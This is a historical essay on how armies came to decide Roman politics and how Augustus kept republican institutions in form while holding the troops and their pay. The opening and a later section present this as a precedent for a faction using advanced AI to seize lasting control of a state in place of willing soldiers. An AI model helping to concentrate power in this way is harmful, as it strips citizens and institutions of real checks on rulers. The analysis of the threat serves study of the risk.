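# The fall of the Roman Republic as a precedent for AI-enabled power concentration

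## How armies came to decide Roman politics, 133 to 31 BC

Some writers on AI argue that a leader or small faction with advanced AI could gain lasting control of a state without abolishing any of its institutions, and they treat the fall of the Roman Republic as a precedent. Between 133 and 23 BC, Rome came under the rule of one man while the Senate still met and citizens still voted. Soldiers are central to the comparison because the Roman seizures of power needed thousands of them to agree, whereas an AI-enabled coup would use advanced AI to do what once took many willing people.

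### The working parts of the Republic

The Republic (*res publica*, roughly "the public's affair") was Rome's government by annually elected magistrates, popular assemblies and the Senate. Roman tradition dated its founding to 509 BC. It had no written constitution, and Romans settled most procedural questions by *mos maiorum*, "the custom of the ancestors". Male citizens voted in person at Rome, in groups rather than individually. Matsusaka (2025), who classes the Republic as a democracy, points out that their assemblies passed all the laws and elected all the magistrates, though most men who won high office came from a small circle of established families.

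Two consuls headed the government. They held *imperium*, the legal power to command troops and give orders, which Romans thought of as the old power of the kings. The historian Bret Devereaux (2023), in the essay series *Collections*, lists the limits on their power. Either consul could stop the other by saying *veto*, "I forbid", in person. Consuls served for one year and by custom waited about ten years before standing again. They couldn't be prosecuted until they left office.

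Ten tribunes of the plebs, also elected yearly, protected ordinary citizens against the magistrates. They had no imperium, but a religious rule forbade anyone to lay hands on them, so a tribune could block an official by standing in the way, and in time tribunes could veto the acts of magistrates and the Senate. They could also propose laws. The Senate, a council of about 300 former magistrates, could not legislate or command, but it steered foreign policy, money and the assignment of armies because magistrates nearly always took its advice. Devereaux attributes this partly to deference and partly to self-interest, since a consul who defied the Senate would be back among its members within the year, needing their help.

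A sacred boundary, the *pomerium*, kept armies out of civilian politics. A general in command of troops could not cross it, and a governor returning from a province gave up his imperium, or power of command, when he did. But the tribunes' powers also ended at the boundary, as Devereaux notes, so nobody could veto a general in the field. He was restrained mainly by the one-year limit on his command. As Rome's wars moved overseas, the Senate began to extend commands beyond a year, at first only briefly. Scipio Aemilianus, consul in 147 BC, got one more year to finish destroying Carthage. In the next century, Pompey spent about five years in back-to-back eastern commands and Caesar spent eight in Gaul.

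### A murdered tribune and a permanent consul

Appian wrote in *Civil Wars*, a Greek history of the second century AD and one of the main surviving accounts, that earlier quarrels between the plebeians and the Senate had ended in concessions. He and most later writers date the end of this pattern to 133. In that year Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune from one of Rome's grandest families, proposed to enforce a limit of 500 *iugera* (about 311 acres) on how much public land each man could hold and to give the surplus to poor citizens.

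Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. Tribunes had normally used the veto to delay bills, but Octavius meant to block this one permanently, and Tiberius would not wait a year for new tribunes. He had the assembly vote Octavius out of office, for which no procedure existed, and had attendants drag him from the speakers' platform. He filled the new land commission with himself, his brother and his father-in-law. When the Senate denied it adequate funding, he passed a law taking over the kingdom of Pergamum, whose king had left it to Rome, and used the money. Devereaux (2025), in a later *Collections* essay that deliberately makes the case against Tiberius, reads these months as proof that a popular tribune could run the whole state. His opponents could still expect him to be gone in a year, until he stood for a second consecutive term. Fighting broke out at the voting place, and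 Scipio Nasica, the chief priest, led a crowd of senators and their followers, armed with makeshift weapons, who killed Tiberius.

No soldiers took part in the killing of Tiberius Gracchus. But two checks on him had failed, his colleague's veto and the single term, and senators had killed a tribune, whom it was sacrilege to harm. Neither side suffered much as a result. The land commission carried on, Devereaux observes, and Nasica left Rome on an embassy, his career probably finished. In 121 Tiberius's brother Gaius died in a similar clash, this time after the Senate had passed an emergency decree calling on the consul to defend the state.

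Romans next set aside the limit on repeated office, and many thought they had a good reason. In 105 the Cimbri, a migrating northern people, destroyed a Roman army at Arausio in southern Gaul. Voters wanted Gaius Marius, who had been consul in 107, to hold the office again, but he was still in Africa after winning a war there. The law forbade them to elect an absent man, or to re-elect anyone before a set interval had passed. According to Plutarch's *Life of Marius*, the people refused to listen to objectors, arguing that the law had been set aside for the general good before. Marius then held the consulship every year from 104 to 100, which brought his total to six. Plutarch adds that the only earlier Roman to hold six consulships had done so over forty-five years.

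By the last of those years Marius had already beaten the Cimbri, so the emergency that had justified the exception was over. He had also enlisted men without property, though historians dispute how much this mattered. In 100 his veterans drove opponents from the assembly with clubs and passed a law that gave them land, so soldiers now had something to gain from the outcome of votes in Rome.

### Sulla's march on Rome, 88 BC

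From 91 to 88, Rome fought its own Italian allies. As that war wound down, the Senate gave the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla, whose army was at Nola in the south, command of the next war, against Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea. Marius, by now an old man, wanted the command, and a tribune, Sulpicius, proposed a law to transfer it to him. Sulla tried to halt the vote by suspending public business, and Sulpicius brought out a mob. According to History of War's *Sulla's First Civil War (88-87 BC)*, Sulla escaped the mob only by sheltering with Marius, and he agreed to let business resume. After the law passed, he reached Nola before the officers Marius had sent to take over the army, and his soldiers killed those officers.

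Sulla and Marius could both claim to be acting lawfully. Sulla was an elected consul, and the Senate had given him his command. The assembly had then voted to give that command to Marius, though Sulpicius had won the vote by violence.

According to Appian, Sulla called the army together and spoke of the insult he had suffered. He did not dare to mention marching on Rome and asked the men only to be ready to obey. They understood what he meant and told him to lead them to Rome. He set off with six legions, perhaps 25,000 to 30,000 men at full strength. All his senior officers except one quaestor (a junior magistrate, usually in charge of an army's money) deserted him and hurried to Rome because they refused to join an attack on their own country.

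Sulla's soldiers and senior officers had different interests. The soldiers expected rich plunder in the East and feared that Marius would enlist other men for the campaign. Once they had killed Marius's officers, they also had reason to fear a Rome that he controlled. The senior officers came from families whose standing depended on elections, the Senate and their reputation at home. A share of eastern plunder would hardly make up for losing that standing, and if Sulla failed they could expect prosecution or worse. Appian credits them with principle, which would have led them to the same choice. Sulla stood to lose the greatest command of his life to Marius, whose allies controlled the streets.

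Appian wrote more than two centuries after the event, so his account of the soldiers' thinking is partly reconstruction. Pollock (2014), in *The Emergence of the Roman Politically Interventionist Legion in 88 BC*, argues that greed is not enough to explain their behavior, since Roman soldiers had always expected to profit from war. He adds that the men had just spent years fighting former comrades in Italy, that political violence had become ordinary, and that they were unsure who legitimately represented the state. Sulla still had subordinates able to command after his officers refused to join him, since Plutarch's *Life of Sulla* names two men who led the assault on the city gate. By "officers", Appian probably means the well-born staff and not the centurions, the professional company commanders. If so, the refusal did Sulla little harm, because the men who ran the legions day to day stayed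 with him.

Three embassies met Sulla's army on the road, and he told each that he had come to free his country from tyrants. His fellow consul, Quintus Pompeius, joined him. A last delegation asked him to halt outside the city. He agreed, but followed close behind when it left. Residents threw stones and tiles from the roofs until he threatened to burn their houses. Marius and Sulpicius led hastily armed supporters against him in what Appian calls the first regular battle inside Rome, fought with trumpets and standards, and then fled.

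Sulla was careful after taking Rome. He publicly punished looters, had Sulpicius's laws annulled, required the Senate's approval before any bill went to the people, and had about twelve opponents declared public enemies. Then he sent the army to Capua and went back to being consul. His restraint did not stop other armies from intervening in politics. Within months the people gave Quintus Pompeius command of another army, but a crowd of its soldiers killed him and its old general resumed control. In 87 the consul Cinna, driven out of Rome by his colleague, appealed in tears to an army in the south. Officers had refused to follow Sulla about a year earlier, but Appian reports that these officers swore to support Cinna and then administered the oath to their men.

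### The old dictatorship and Sulla's

Cinna and Marius took Rome by force in 87. Marius died soon afterwards, but his faction still held the city when Sulla returned from the East in 83 with an army that had served under him for more than five years. Sulla won a second civil war and in 82 revived the dictatorship, which Romans had not used for 120 years.

The traditional Roman dictator was an emergency official. On the Senate's advice, a consul appointed him for a stated task, usually a military campaign. He served until he finished it or for six months, whichever came first. The other magistrates stayed in office, he could not make law by decree, and by the third century he had no control over the tribunes. In his essay on the dictatorship, Devereaux counts about 85 such terms between 501 and 202 BC and no attempts to seize the state. To seize it, a dictator would have had to turn a citizen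 militia against its own assemblies after commanding it for a few months.

Sulla kept the title of dictator but little else of the traditional office. With both consuls dead, the Senate chose an *interrex*, a five-day caretaker whose only job was to hold elections. Sulla instructed him to propose a law making Sulla dictator until Sulla had put the state on a firm footing. The law set no time limit and let him legislate by decree, remake the Senate's membership and ignore the tribunes. Appian writes that the voters welcomed this "as an image and semblance of freedom".

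The killing had already begun when Sulla posted lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, a practice known as proscription. He paid the killers and informers, threatened anyone who hid a victim, and confiscated the property of the dead. Thein's *Defining Proscription* gives 520 names on the first three lists and later totals that range from about 2,000 to 4,700. Sulla also took land from whole towns that had opposed him and settled his veterans on it. Appian saw that these veterans could keep their farms only while Sulla's acts remained in force, so they defended those acts even after his death. Sulla also freed more than 10,000 slaves of proscribed men, made them citizens and gave them his family name.

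Sulla still let the people elect consuls, who served under him, and in 80 BC he held the consulship himself. He barred tribunes from any later office so that ambitious men would avoid the post, and he wrote into law the ten-year interval before a man could hold the same office again. When one of his best commanders stood for consul without having held the lower offices, Sulla had him killed in the Forum.

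By 79 Sulla had resigned as dictator, dismissed his bodyguard and taken to walking in the Forum with a few friends. Appian found it almost incredible that a man with so many enemies would do this, and guessed that he was tired of power. But Sulla risked less than it seemed, because by Appian's count 120,000 of his former soldiers lived in Italy, many of them on land he had given them, and their safety depended on his. He died in 78. The tribunes had their full powers back by 70, but Sulla's example of what a general could do with a loyal army remained.

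### Pompey, Caesar and the crossing of the Rubicon

Sulla's measures helped produce the next such generals. He had killed many of the Senate's experienced commanders, and he kept the consuls in Italy during their year in office. As Devereaux explains, the Senate therefore came to rely on long special commands for a few men. Pompey, who had risen as one of Sulla's young officers, gained most. In 67 a tribune's law gave him command against the pirates across the Mediterranean, and in 66 another law added the war with Mithridates. He stayed in the East until 62, then disbanded his army when he landed in Italy, to general relief. The safeguards of short terms and Senate control over commands had largely gone by then, and whether to disband was his choice.

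In 52 BC Rome also broke its rule of having two consuls. The year began with no consuls in office. Gang warfare had led to riots and the burning of the Senate house, and there was talk of making Pompey dictator. Cato, a stern defender of the old order, and his allies proposed making Pompey sole consul instead. Plutarch explains in the *Life of Pompey* that they hoped a legal office would divert him from outright dictatorship. Pompey already governed the Spanish provinces and their legions through deputies, so as consul he held both an army and the chief magistracy, and he had no colleague to veto him until later that year.

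Julius Caesar had meanwhile commanded in Gaul since 58. He wanted to go straight from that command to a second consulship, because his enemies could prosecute him if he spent any time in between as a private citizen. They wanted him to give up his army first. In January 49 the Senate overrode the tribunes who vetoed this demand and passed an emergency decree, and two tribunes fled to Caesar. He led a legion across the Rubicon, the small river between his province and Italy. This was illegal, because a governor's right to command (imperium) was valid only within his assigned province. His soldiers and most of his senior officers followed him. The best known exception, Titus Labienus, joined Pompey.

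Caesar became dictator that year through a special law, as Sulla had, and was repeatedly reappointed while he fought and won the civil war. Like Sulla, he could legislate by decree and threatened tribunes who obstructed him. But in February 44 he took the title *dictator perpetuo*, dictator for life. Devereaux suggests that many of Caesar's own supporters in the Senate had been waiting for him to resign, as Sulla had, and that the new title ended their hopes. A group of senators stabbed him to death on 15 March. His lieutenant Mark Antony then passed a law that abolished the dictatorship and made accepting it a capital crime.

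### The Triumvirate and Actium

The assassins had no army in the city and no plan for controlling those outside it. Octavian, Caesar's eighteen-year-old great-nephew and adopted heir, used his own money and Caesar's name to recruit Caesar's veterans. In 43 he marched on Rome and took the consulship at nineteen. He then came to terms with Antony and with Marcus Lepidus, another of Caesar's commanders.

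The three agreed to create a new magistracy for themselves, with consular power for five years. They would name the yearly magistrates in advance and divide the western provinces among themselves. Appian thought they may have avoided the title "dictator" because Antony's own law had abolished the dictatorship. They entered Rome on three successive days, each with a legion and a guard unit. Appian writes that armed men surrounded the assembly when a tribune proposed the law creating their office. The vote was formally valid, and it gave three generals control of the state through a bill from a tribune, whose office existed to block the abuse of power. They then issued proscription lists of their own, and the orator Cicero was among those killed.

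The partners defeated Caesar's assassins at Philippi in Greece in 42 and then turned on each other. In 36 Octavian won over Lepidus's soldiers and pushed him aside. Antony held the East in alliance with Cleopatra, queen of Egypt. In September of 31 Octavian's fleet beat theirs off Actium, on the west coast of Greece, and Antony's legions on shore soon negotiated their own surrender. Antony and Cleopatra killed themselves the next year, which left no Roman commander with an army to oppose Octavian's.

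## How Augustus kept the institutions and held the power

After Actium, Octavian commanded every Roman army and could have ruled on that basis alone. Instead, he kept the Senate, the consuls and the elections, and had the Senate and people formally grant him his powers in 27 and 23 BC. Historians call the resulting system the Principate, after *princeps*, "first citizen", a word Romans had long used for any leading statesman. *The Death of the Roman Republic?* (Lane, 2026) quotes the historian Erich Gruen's observation that *princeps* was never the title of an office. Octavian, who took the name Augustus in 27 BC, ruled through separate powers, most of which had republican names.

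### A test for form and control

The comparison with AI depends on the idea that institutions can continue in form while control lies elsewhere. An institution continues in form if it still meets, fills its posts by recognised procedures and makes decisions that officials carry out. It has lost control if one person can overrule it on any matter he cares about and its members have no workable way to remove him. Both can be true for years without anyone having to admit it, because a ruler who cares about a few matters can leave the institution to decide the rest. Counting meetings and laws therefore proves little. Four questions get closer:

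- Who commands the troops?
- Who pays them?
- Who picks the office-holders?
- Who can say no to the ruler and survive?

In 150 BC the Senate assigned the armies and supervised the treasury that paid them. Voters chose the magistrates, and a tribune could veto a consul without fear of violence.

### The provinces and the legions, 27 BC

In January 27 BC Octavian, consul for the seventh time, told the Senate he was giving back control of the state. The senators pressed him to keep some of it, and Devereaux, in *The Afterlife of the Roman Republic*, regards the scene as choreographed. Octavian agreed to govern certain provinces for ten years. Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, written in Greek by a senator of the third century AD, lists them as most of Spain, all of Gaul, Syria and its neighbours, Cyprus and Egypt. Asia, Africa, Greece, Macedonia and several others went back to the Senate.

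Governors of the Senate's provinces drew their posts by lot and served for a year. According to Cassius Dio, they carried no sword and wore no uniform. Augustus chose the legates who governed his own provinces and kept them in post for as long as he liked. They wore a sword as a mark of their right to execute soldiers. The legates were also senators, but they commanded in Augustus's name, and he took the credit for their victories.

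Augustus said he was taking on the dangerous provinces and leaving the Senate the peaceful ones. Dio thought he really wanted the senators unarmed. Dio could only guess at Augustus's motives, and he lived under emperors who were monarchs in all but name, but the distribution of the legions supports him. Italy and the Senate's provinces had almost none of the empire's soldiers, though Devereaux estimates that they held about half of its people, and Asia and Africa were among its richest regions. Macedonia was the main exception at first, until its legions passed to Augustus in about 10 BC, by Devereaux's dating.

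Augustus gave his own version in the *Res Gestae* ("achievements"), an account of his career that he left for display on bronze near his mausoleum. In chapter 34 he writes that he transferred the state from his own control to the Senate and people. After that, he says, "I excelled all in authority" (in the translation Lane uses), but he had no more power than his colleagues in each magistracy. Authority (*auctoritas*) was the standing that led others to follow a man's advice, while power (*potestas*) was the legal right to act that came with an office.

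Augustus's claim that he had no more legal power than his colleagues in office is close to true of the consulship taken alone. Until 23 BC he had a fellow consul every year with the same legal rights. But the other consul had no block of provinces full of legions. Augustus was comparing himself with his partners in one office, when his strength came from holding several sets of powers together. After 23 the comparison made even less sense, because some of his most important powers no longer came with an office he shared with anyone.

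### Powers without offices, 23 BC

By 23 BC Augustus had been consul for nine years running, which left ambitious senators only one consulship a year to compete for. Devereaux counts this among the main causes of discontent in the Senate. Augustus resigned the post midyear and chose as his replacement Lucius Sestius, who had fought for Caesar's assassin Brutus and still kept portraits of him. Cassius Dio reports that the Senate responded by voting Augustus two grants of authority, which together gave him more power than the consulship had.

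Augustus held the power of a tribune for life but never took the title, since a patrician could not legally be a tribune. He gained a tribune's veto, protection from harm and right to propose laws, and he could also summon the Senate and put one item of business before every meeting. Cassius Dio adds that anyone with this power could execute without trial a person who wronged him, even in words. An ordinary tribune left office after a year and had nine colleagues who could block him. Augustus asked the Senate for a colleague in the tribunician power five times and mentions this as proof of his moderation, but the colleagues were his son-in-law Agrippa and his stepson Tiberius.

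The other grant was a superior form of imperium, the power of command. Augustus was a proconsul, a governor with a consul's imperium, and in every province he now outranked the governor. He also kept his imperium inside the pomerium, the boundary that had barred generals in command from city politics, so he now held a general's command and a tribune's veto at the same time. Historians still argue over the exact legal terms, partly because the fullest account is Dio's, written in Greek more than two centuries later.

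The historian David Stockton, whom Lane quotes, thinks that Augustus limited his powers in the settlement of 27 BC by defining them, but that the settlement of 23 BC was "far less republican". The main difference was how long he could hold power. The Republic had relied on one-year terms, and from 23 Augustus held a central civilian power for life.

Augustus turned down powers that would have made his control obvious. In 22 BC, during a food shortage, the people and Senate offered him the dictatorship and a consulship for life, and he refused both. He had little practical use for a dictatorship by then, and he knew that Caesar had been killed after becoming dictator for life. Augustus writes that he also refused to become sole overseer of laws and morals, and instead used his tribunician power to do what the Senate wanted. Dio, however, says he accepted supervision of morals in five-year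 terms.

### An emergency with a renewable term

The ten-year command Augustus received in 27 BC never lapsed. According to Cassius Dio, he was given five more years, then another five, and then three further terms of ten. He died in AD 14, early in the last term. Dio also writes that in 23 BC the Senate made him proconsul for life, which seems to contradict these renewals. The most likely explanation is that his rank was permanent, while his assignment to particular provinces was for a fixed term.

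The historian John Rich calls the process "making the emergency permanent". Lane reports Rich's view that the provincial command began as a limited measure for a disordered world and became a permanent part of the regime, justified throughout by the need to keep the peace. *Augustus* (Rey, 2016), a review of Frédéric Hurlet's biography, cites the same essay and describes a state of emergency that was absorbed into the institutions. The renewals preserved the principle that the Senate and people had lent the power. But a senator who opposed the renewal in 18 BC would have been asking Augustus to hand over most of the army, and there was no other army to force him to. Later emperors received their powers for life at the start, but Dio notes that they still held a celebration every ten years, as if renewing them.

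Lane describes Augustus's method as an ancient version of "autocratic legalism". Scheppele (2018) uses the term in *Autocratic Legalism* for leaders who use an election victory and constitutional and legal changes to serve an illiberal agenda. They remove the checks on themselves through steps that each look lawful. Lane argues that each phase of Augustus's rule likewise had a legal basis, but this did not guarantee anyone's freedom.

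Scheppele's term "autocratic legalism" fits Augustus's conduct after 27 BC better than his rise. The leaders she describes win elections and then use the law to gain control they do not yet have. Octavian first became consul by marching on Rome, and he had won the civil wars before the first settlement in 27. The law then gave him a position that senators could serve under without disgrace and that he could pass on to a successor.

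### Who paid the soldiers

Soldiers in the civil wars had depended on their own generals for land, and Augustus made himself the only general who could provide it. He ended the wars with perhaps sixty legions, counting Antony's, and kept fewer than half. Augustus writes that about 500,000 citizens had sworn the military oath to him, and that he settled or sent home more than 300,000 of them and gave them all land or money. He paid 600 million sesterces for land in Italy and 260 million for land in the provinces. A legionary's basic pay was 900 sesterces a year, so the land cost about as much as seven years' basic pay for all the legions he kept. Later he gave 400 million in cash to retiring soldiers. These are his own figures, from a document written to praise him, but even a much smaller total would have been more than any other Roman could pay.

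Much of the money came from war, above all from Egypt. The *Res Gestae* says that Augustus added Egypt to the empire of the Roman people, but he gave the Senate less access to it than to any other large province. He appointed a knight to govern it, a man from the wealthy order below the senators, and barred senators from entering without his permission. Egypt produced large revenues and grain that Rome relied on, so a rival who held it could have paid an army and starved the city.

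Augustus could not fund a standing army through private generosity indefinitely. Cassius Dio reports that in AD 5 soldiers were angry about their rewards and refused to serve beyond their term. They won a fixed discharge payment of 12,000 sesterces after twenty years. The Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own troops, got 20,000 after sixteen. The next year Augustus set up a military treasury to cover these payments and put in 170 million sesterces of his own, enough to pay about 14,000 legionaries on discharge.

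The treasury also needed a regular income, and Augustus told each senator to propose a source in writing. Cassius Dio writes that Augustus approved none of their ideas and imposed a 5 percent tax on inheritances, exempting close relatives and the very poor. He said he had found the tax in Caesar's papers. When senators objected to it some years later, he again invited alternatives, then announced a tax on land and houses and sent men out to list everyone's property. Cassius Dio explains that Augustus meant to frighten the senators into accepting the inheritance tax, which they did. The Senate had discussed the question twice without deciding it either time. Three former praetors, chosen by lot, ran the fund, in keeping with republican custom.

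The military treasury also gave soldiers a stake in the system as well as in the individual emperor. Sulla's veterans had defended his laws because their farms depended on those laws. After AD 6, a legionary could expect his discharge money from a public fund, whoever was emperor.

### What the Senate, courts and voters still did

The old institutions still had work to do, and Augustus needed them. Every province needed a governor and a finance officer, every legion needed a commander, and the capital had courts and a treasury to run. Rome had no civil service, and Devereaux points out that the Senate, as a body of former magistrates, was the only reliable source of men with the experience to fill these posts. He adds that Caesar's murder had shown how dangerous those men could be if they had no share in government. Keeping the Senate at work filled the posts and reduced the danger.

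Senators therefore had real jobs. The Senate filled the governorships of Asia and Africa. Praetors ran the courts in Rome and set out each year how they would apply the law, a freedom they kept until the second century. Senate decrees gained the force of law, which they had lacked under the Republic. To ease the competition for the consulship, Augustus had consuls resign partway through the year so others could serve. A former consul could hope to govern a province or command an army. Devereaux notes that magistrates had wide discretion on the many matters that did not interest the emperor.

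Voters lost more than senators did. For some time they could still choose a man Augustus had not picked. In the 20s BC Egnatius Rufus organised his slaves into a fire service for Rome and became so popular that the people elected him praetor, contrary to law. According to Cassius Dio, he then slighted Augustus by publishing a notice boasting that he had handed over the city intact. He later sought the consulship, but the presiding consul refused to accept him as a candidate, and he was executed for conspiracy. In AD 5 a law gave select groups of senators and knights the first vote, which nearly settled the result. In AD 14, under Tiberius, the Senate took over the choice of magistrates. Lane, citing Richard Talbert's history of the imperial Senate, notes that assemblies still met to approve the results in the early third century.

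The tribunes show how an office can survive after losing its purpose. Ten still took office each year and could veto the Senate, but none could safely veto Augustus. Cassius Dio writes that by 12 BC so few men wanted the post that Augustus made the serving magistrates nominate candidates.

Rey sets out two of the best-known readings of this mixture. In the nineteenth century, Theodor Mommsen saw a joint government of emperor and Senate. In the twentieth, Ronald Syme saw a party leader at the head of an oligarchy that the constitution barely concealed. Mommsen's view describes the daily work of administration fairly well. Syme has the better case on the four questions, because the Senate never controlled the army or the money to pay it, and it chose office-holders only where the emperor had no favourite.

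### A lasting system and insecure rulers

Augustus ruled for more than forty years after Actium and died in his bed, but he faced opposition. In about 23 or 22 BC, a former governor of Macedonia, Marcus Primus, stood trial for starting an unauthorised war and claimed that Augustus had approved it. Augustus came to the court uninvited and denied this. Primus's advocate, Murena, demanded to know who had summoned Augustus, and some of the jurors voted to acquit. Soon afterwards Murena was accused of joining a plot against Augustus and killed. Jurors could still vote against Augustus's testimony, but most men would have known what happened to the lawyer who challenged him in public.

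Augustus's death in AD 14 exposed a weakness in this arrangement. Cooley (2019), in *From the Augustan Principate to the Invention of the Age of Augustus*, argues that the Senate and people had granted Augustus formal powers but that Romans treated his authority as a personal quality, so Tiberius had difficulty taking over the role. Tiberius already had the tribunician power and command of the armies. Even so, the legions on the Danube and the Rhine mutinied within weeks. They complained of low pay and of being kept in service far too long, and some on the Rhine offered to make Tiberius's nephew Germanicus emperor, which he refused. Concessions, some later withdrawn, and executions ended the revolts.

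The soldiers in Rome had even more influence. Augustus had stationed part of the Praetorian Guard in and around the city, where the Republic had kept no garrison. In AD 41 officers of the Guard killed the emperor Caligula, and senators met to discuss restoring the old liberty. Guardsmen meanwhile found his uncle Claudius in the palace and took him to their camp. The consuls sent tribunes to forbid him to accept power and tell him to submit to the Senate, people and laws. Cassius Dio writes that the senators gave way only when their own soldiers deserted them, and then voted Claudius the remaining imperial powers. This was the Senate's best chance to take back control, and it failed because the Senate did not control the troops.

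Joseph Saleh, a risk analyst, found that 62 percent of the 69 rulers from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, died violently (Georgia Tech, 2020). But the Principate lasted about three centuries, because the men who killed an emperor usually wanted a better one or wanted to rule themselves.

The civil war of AD 69 was the most severe early test of Augustus's system. Nero had killed himself the year before, after losing the support of the Guard and the Senate. Four men then held power in little more than a year: Galba, Otho, Vitellius and Vespasian. Provincial armies put three of them forward and the Guard the fourth, so any large army could hope to make an emperor. None of the four gave the provinces and legions back to the Senate. When Vespasian won, the Senate and people passed a law setting out his powers, part of which survives on a bronze tablet in Rome. Several clauses grant him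 rights because Augustus, Tiberius and Claudius had held them.

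## Why the Republic fell: the competing explanations

Historians disagree about why the Roman Republic fell, partly because they are explaining different things. In *The Crisis of the Roman Republic*, Santangelo traces the debate from the Middle Ages onwards and notes that writers use "crisis" both for a condition lasting generations and for a short emergency in which someone has to act. Historians who mean the long condition look for causes in 133 BC or earlier, while those who mean the emergency look at the winter of 50 to 49 BC, when Caesar and the Senate failed to agree on terms.

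### A city's constitution and an empire

The French philosopher Montesquieu gave the classic structural answer in a 1734 book on the Romans. While Rome ruled only Italy, he argued, soldiers remained citizens, a new consul raised a new army each year, and the Senate could watch its generals. Once the legions fought beyond the Alps and the sea, they stayed abroad for several campaigns at a time. The soldiers placed their hopes in their general, and he realized that he no longer had to obey. Montesquieu did not blame the quarrels between the Senate and the people, which he thought any free state would have.

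He also blamed the growth of the citizen body. Rome ended its war with the Italian allies by making them citizens, and he thought the new voters brought with them local interests and loyalties to powerful protectors. The surviving census totals rose from about 394,000 male citizens in 115 BC to about 910,000 in 70 BC, and citizens still had to be in Rome to vote.

The main difficulty for Montesquieu's account is timing. Rome had governed Sicily since 241 BC and had kept armies in Spain since 218, yet no general marched on the city until 88. Overseas empire may have been necessary for the collapse, and it can explain why the Republic was under strain in 88, but it doesn't explain how the Republic had coped for the previous century and a half.

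### A crisis without an alternative

The German historian Christian Meier asked why the Romans didn't repair a system that was visibly failing. In *Res publica amissa* ("the lost republic", 1966) and its later edition, he described a "crisis without alternative", in which the constitution no longer worked but nobody could replace it. Men who held power were content with the rules that had given it to them. Discontented groups wanted land, citizenship or a command for their favourite, but had no other constitution in mind.

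Meier tied this to the way senators formed alliances. Hölkeskamp (2025), in *Politics and Power in the Roman Republic*, credits him with showing that each senator had obligations to many others, which led him to side with different people on different issues. Two men might cooperate over a trial and oppose each other over a land bill. Such alliances could get a man elected, but they were too short-lived to carry a programme of constitutional change. Someone could still force through a solution to a single problem, with a special command or by overriding a veto, but doing so weakened the rules each time.

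Sulla's dictatorship is good evidence for Meier's explanation, since Sulla used its unlimited powers only to strengthen the Senate's old position. Caesar's assassins also had no new constitution to offer.

Vervaet, Dart and Rafferty dispute Meier's thesis in a chapter of *How Republics Die* (2025), a volume on the end of the Republic and later cases. They argue that the Roman elite consciously resisted reform rather than lacking the imagination for it. *Reform Aversion and the Death of the Roman Republic* (2024) contrasts the Senate's resistance to Tiberius Gracchus with the reforms the Senate and assemblies carried out between 367 and 287 BC. In that period plebeians gained the right to be consul, and the decisions of their assembly became binding on all citizens. Romans had therefore changed their constitution under pressure before, without a civil war.

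Gregory Golden, whose work Santangelo discusses, offers a third explanation. He thinks the Romans had plenty of time to solve their problems but no arbitrator whom all sides accepted as fair. This would explain why sensible proposals failed even when many senators saw the need for them. On soldiers' rewards, though, the evidence points more to unwillingness, because senators knew what the veterans wanted and had the money to pay for it.

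### Soldiers, land and the Senate's refusal

P. A. Brunt, an Oxford historian, centred his explanation on those rewards in a 1962 article, *The Army and the Land in the Roman Revolution*. He argued that most legionaries came from the rural poor. The state conscripted them, kept them in service for years on low pay and gave them no regular reward when they left. A commander who could get them farms offered them something the Senate would not.

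His best example is Pompey's veterans. According to Plutarch, Pompey's eastern conquests raised Rome's yearly revenue from 200 million sesterces to 340 million, on the usual reading of the passage. In 60 BC a tribune proposed to spend five years of the new income on land, largely for the veterans. The Senate's leaders opposed him, and one of the consuls resisted so stubbornly that the tribune put him in prison, but the bill failed. A year later Caesar, as consul, passed a land law after a crowd drove his fellow consul from the Forum. The veterans got farms, which they owed to Caesar and Pompey.

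Brunt's explanation accounts for the timing of the Republic's fall better than Montesquieu's does, because the demand for land became acute only in the late second century. But it depends on who the soldiers were, and historians have changed their minds about that.

### The "Marian reforms"

Many textbooks said soldiers became loyal to their generals because Marius opened the legions to men without property in 107 BC. On this account, these recruits became professional soldiers with no livelihood outside the army, so they depended on their general. Historians also attributed changes in equipment, tactics and rewards to Marius, and called all these changes the "Marian reforms". Mathew's popular article *Marian Reforms* (2020) still describes a set of reforms through which Marius transformed the army.

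Specialists have largely given up the idea of the Marian reforms. Devereaux summarised their case in a 2026 conference paper, *Unlearning the Marian Reforms*, and posted the abstract on his blog, ACOUP. He concludes that historians should abandon the idea altogether, and describes a long process of change that began well before Marius and ended no earlier than the reign of Tiberius. The paper condenses his 2023 ACOUP essay, *The Marian Reforms Weren't a Thing*, which checks each supposed reform against the evidence.

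Recruitment matters most for the argument about loyalty. Marius enlisted volunteers in 107, most of them too poor to qualify for the normal levy, as Sallust reported within about seventy years. But Scipio Africanus had already taken volunteers in 205, and Scipio Aemilianus took about 4,000 in 134, both because the Senate would not let them conscript. Rome had also used propertyless men in emergencies, including the war against King Pyrrhus in 280. Marius did not make a habit of enlisting volunteers, either. For his next war, against the Cimbri, he took over an army that another consul had conscripted in the usual way.

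Conscription also continued long after Marius. Devereaux finds levies in 55, 52, 50 and 49 BC, and again in AD 6 and 9. He concedes that officials would have struggled to enforce the property rule after 69 BC, because Rome completed no census between then and 28 BC. Poor volunteers probably did become more common, but gradually, and mostly after Marius died.

The rest of the package fares no better:

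- **Rewards.** Devereaux cites seventeen passages in Livy for generals sharing out spoils between 201 and 167 BC, and Rome had long founded colonies on conquered land.
- **Citizenship.** Marius gave it to two allied cohorts, about 1,000 men, and a few other veterans. He had 32,000 men at the battle of Vercellae, perhaps half of them allies. Had generals been making citizens of Italian soldiers in large numbers, the allies would have had little reason to revolt in 91.
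- **Tactics.** No ancient writer credits Marius with replacing the maniple, a unit of about 120 men, with the cohort of about 480. M. J. V. Bell argued in 1965 that commanders developed the cohort in Spain during the second century. Michael Dobson's later study of the Roman siege camps at Numantia supports him, since one camp from the 130s seems to have been laid out for cohorts.
- **Equipment.** Plutarch says Marius gave the javelin a wooden rivet that broke on impact. Archaeologists have found many javelins of the period, but none with that change.

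A gap in the sources helps explain the mistake. Polybius and the surviving books of Livy describe the army in detail until the mid-second century BC. The next comparable account is Caesar's, from the 50s BC, and his army looks very different. Marius was the most famous general in between, and ancient authors liked to credit great men with changes that had taken generations. Devereaux places the decisive break under Augustus, who created the long-service army with fixed discharge payments.

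### What is left of the loyalty argument

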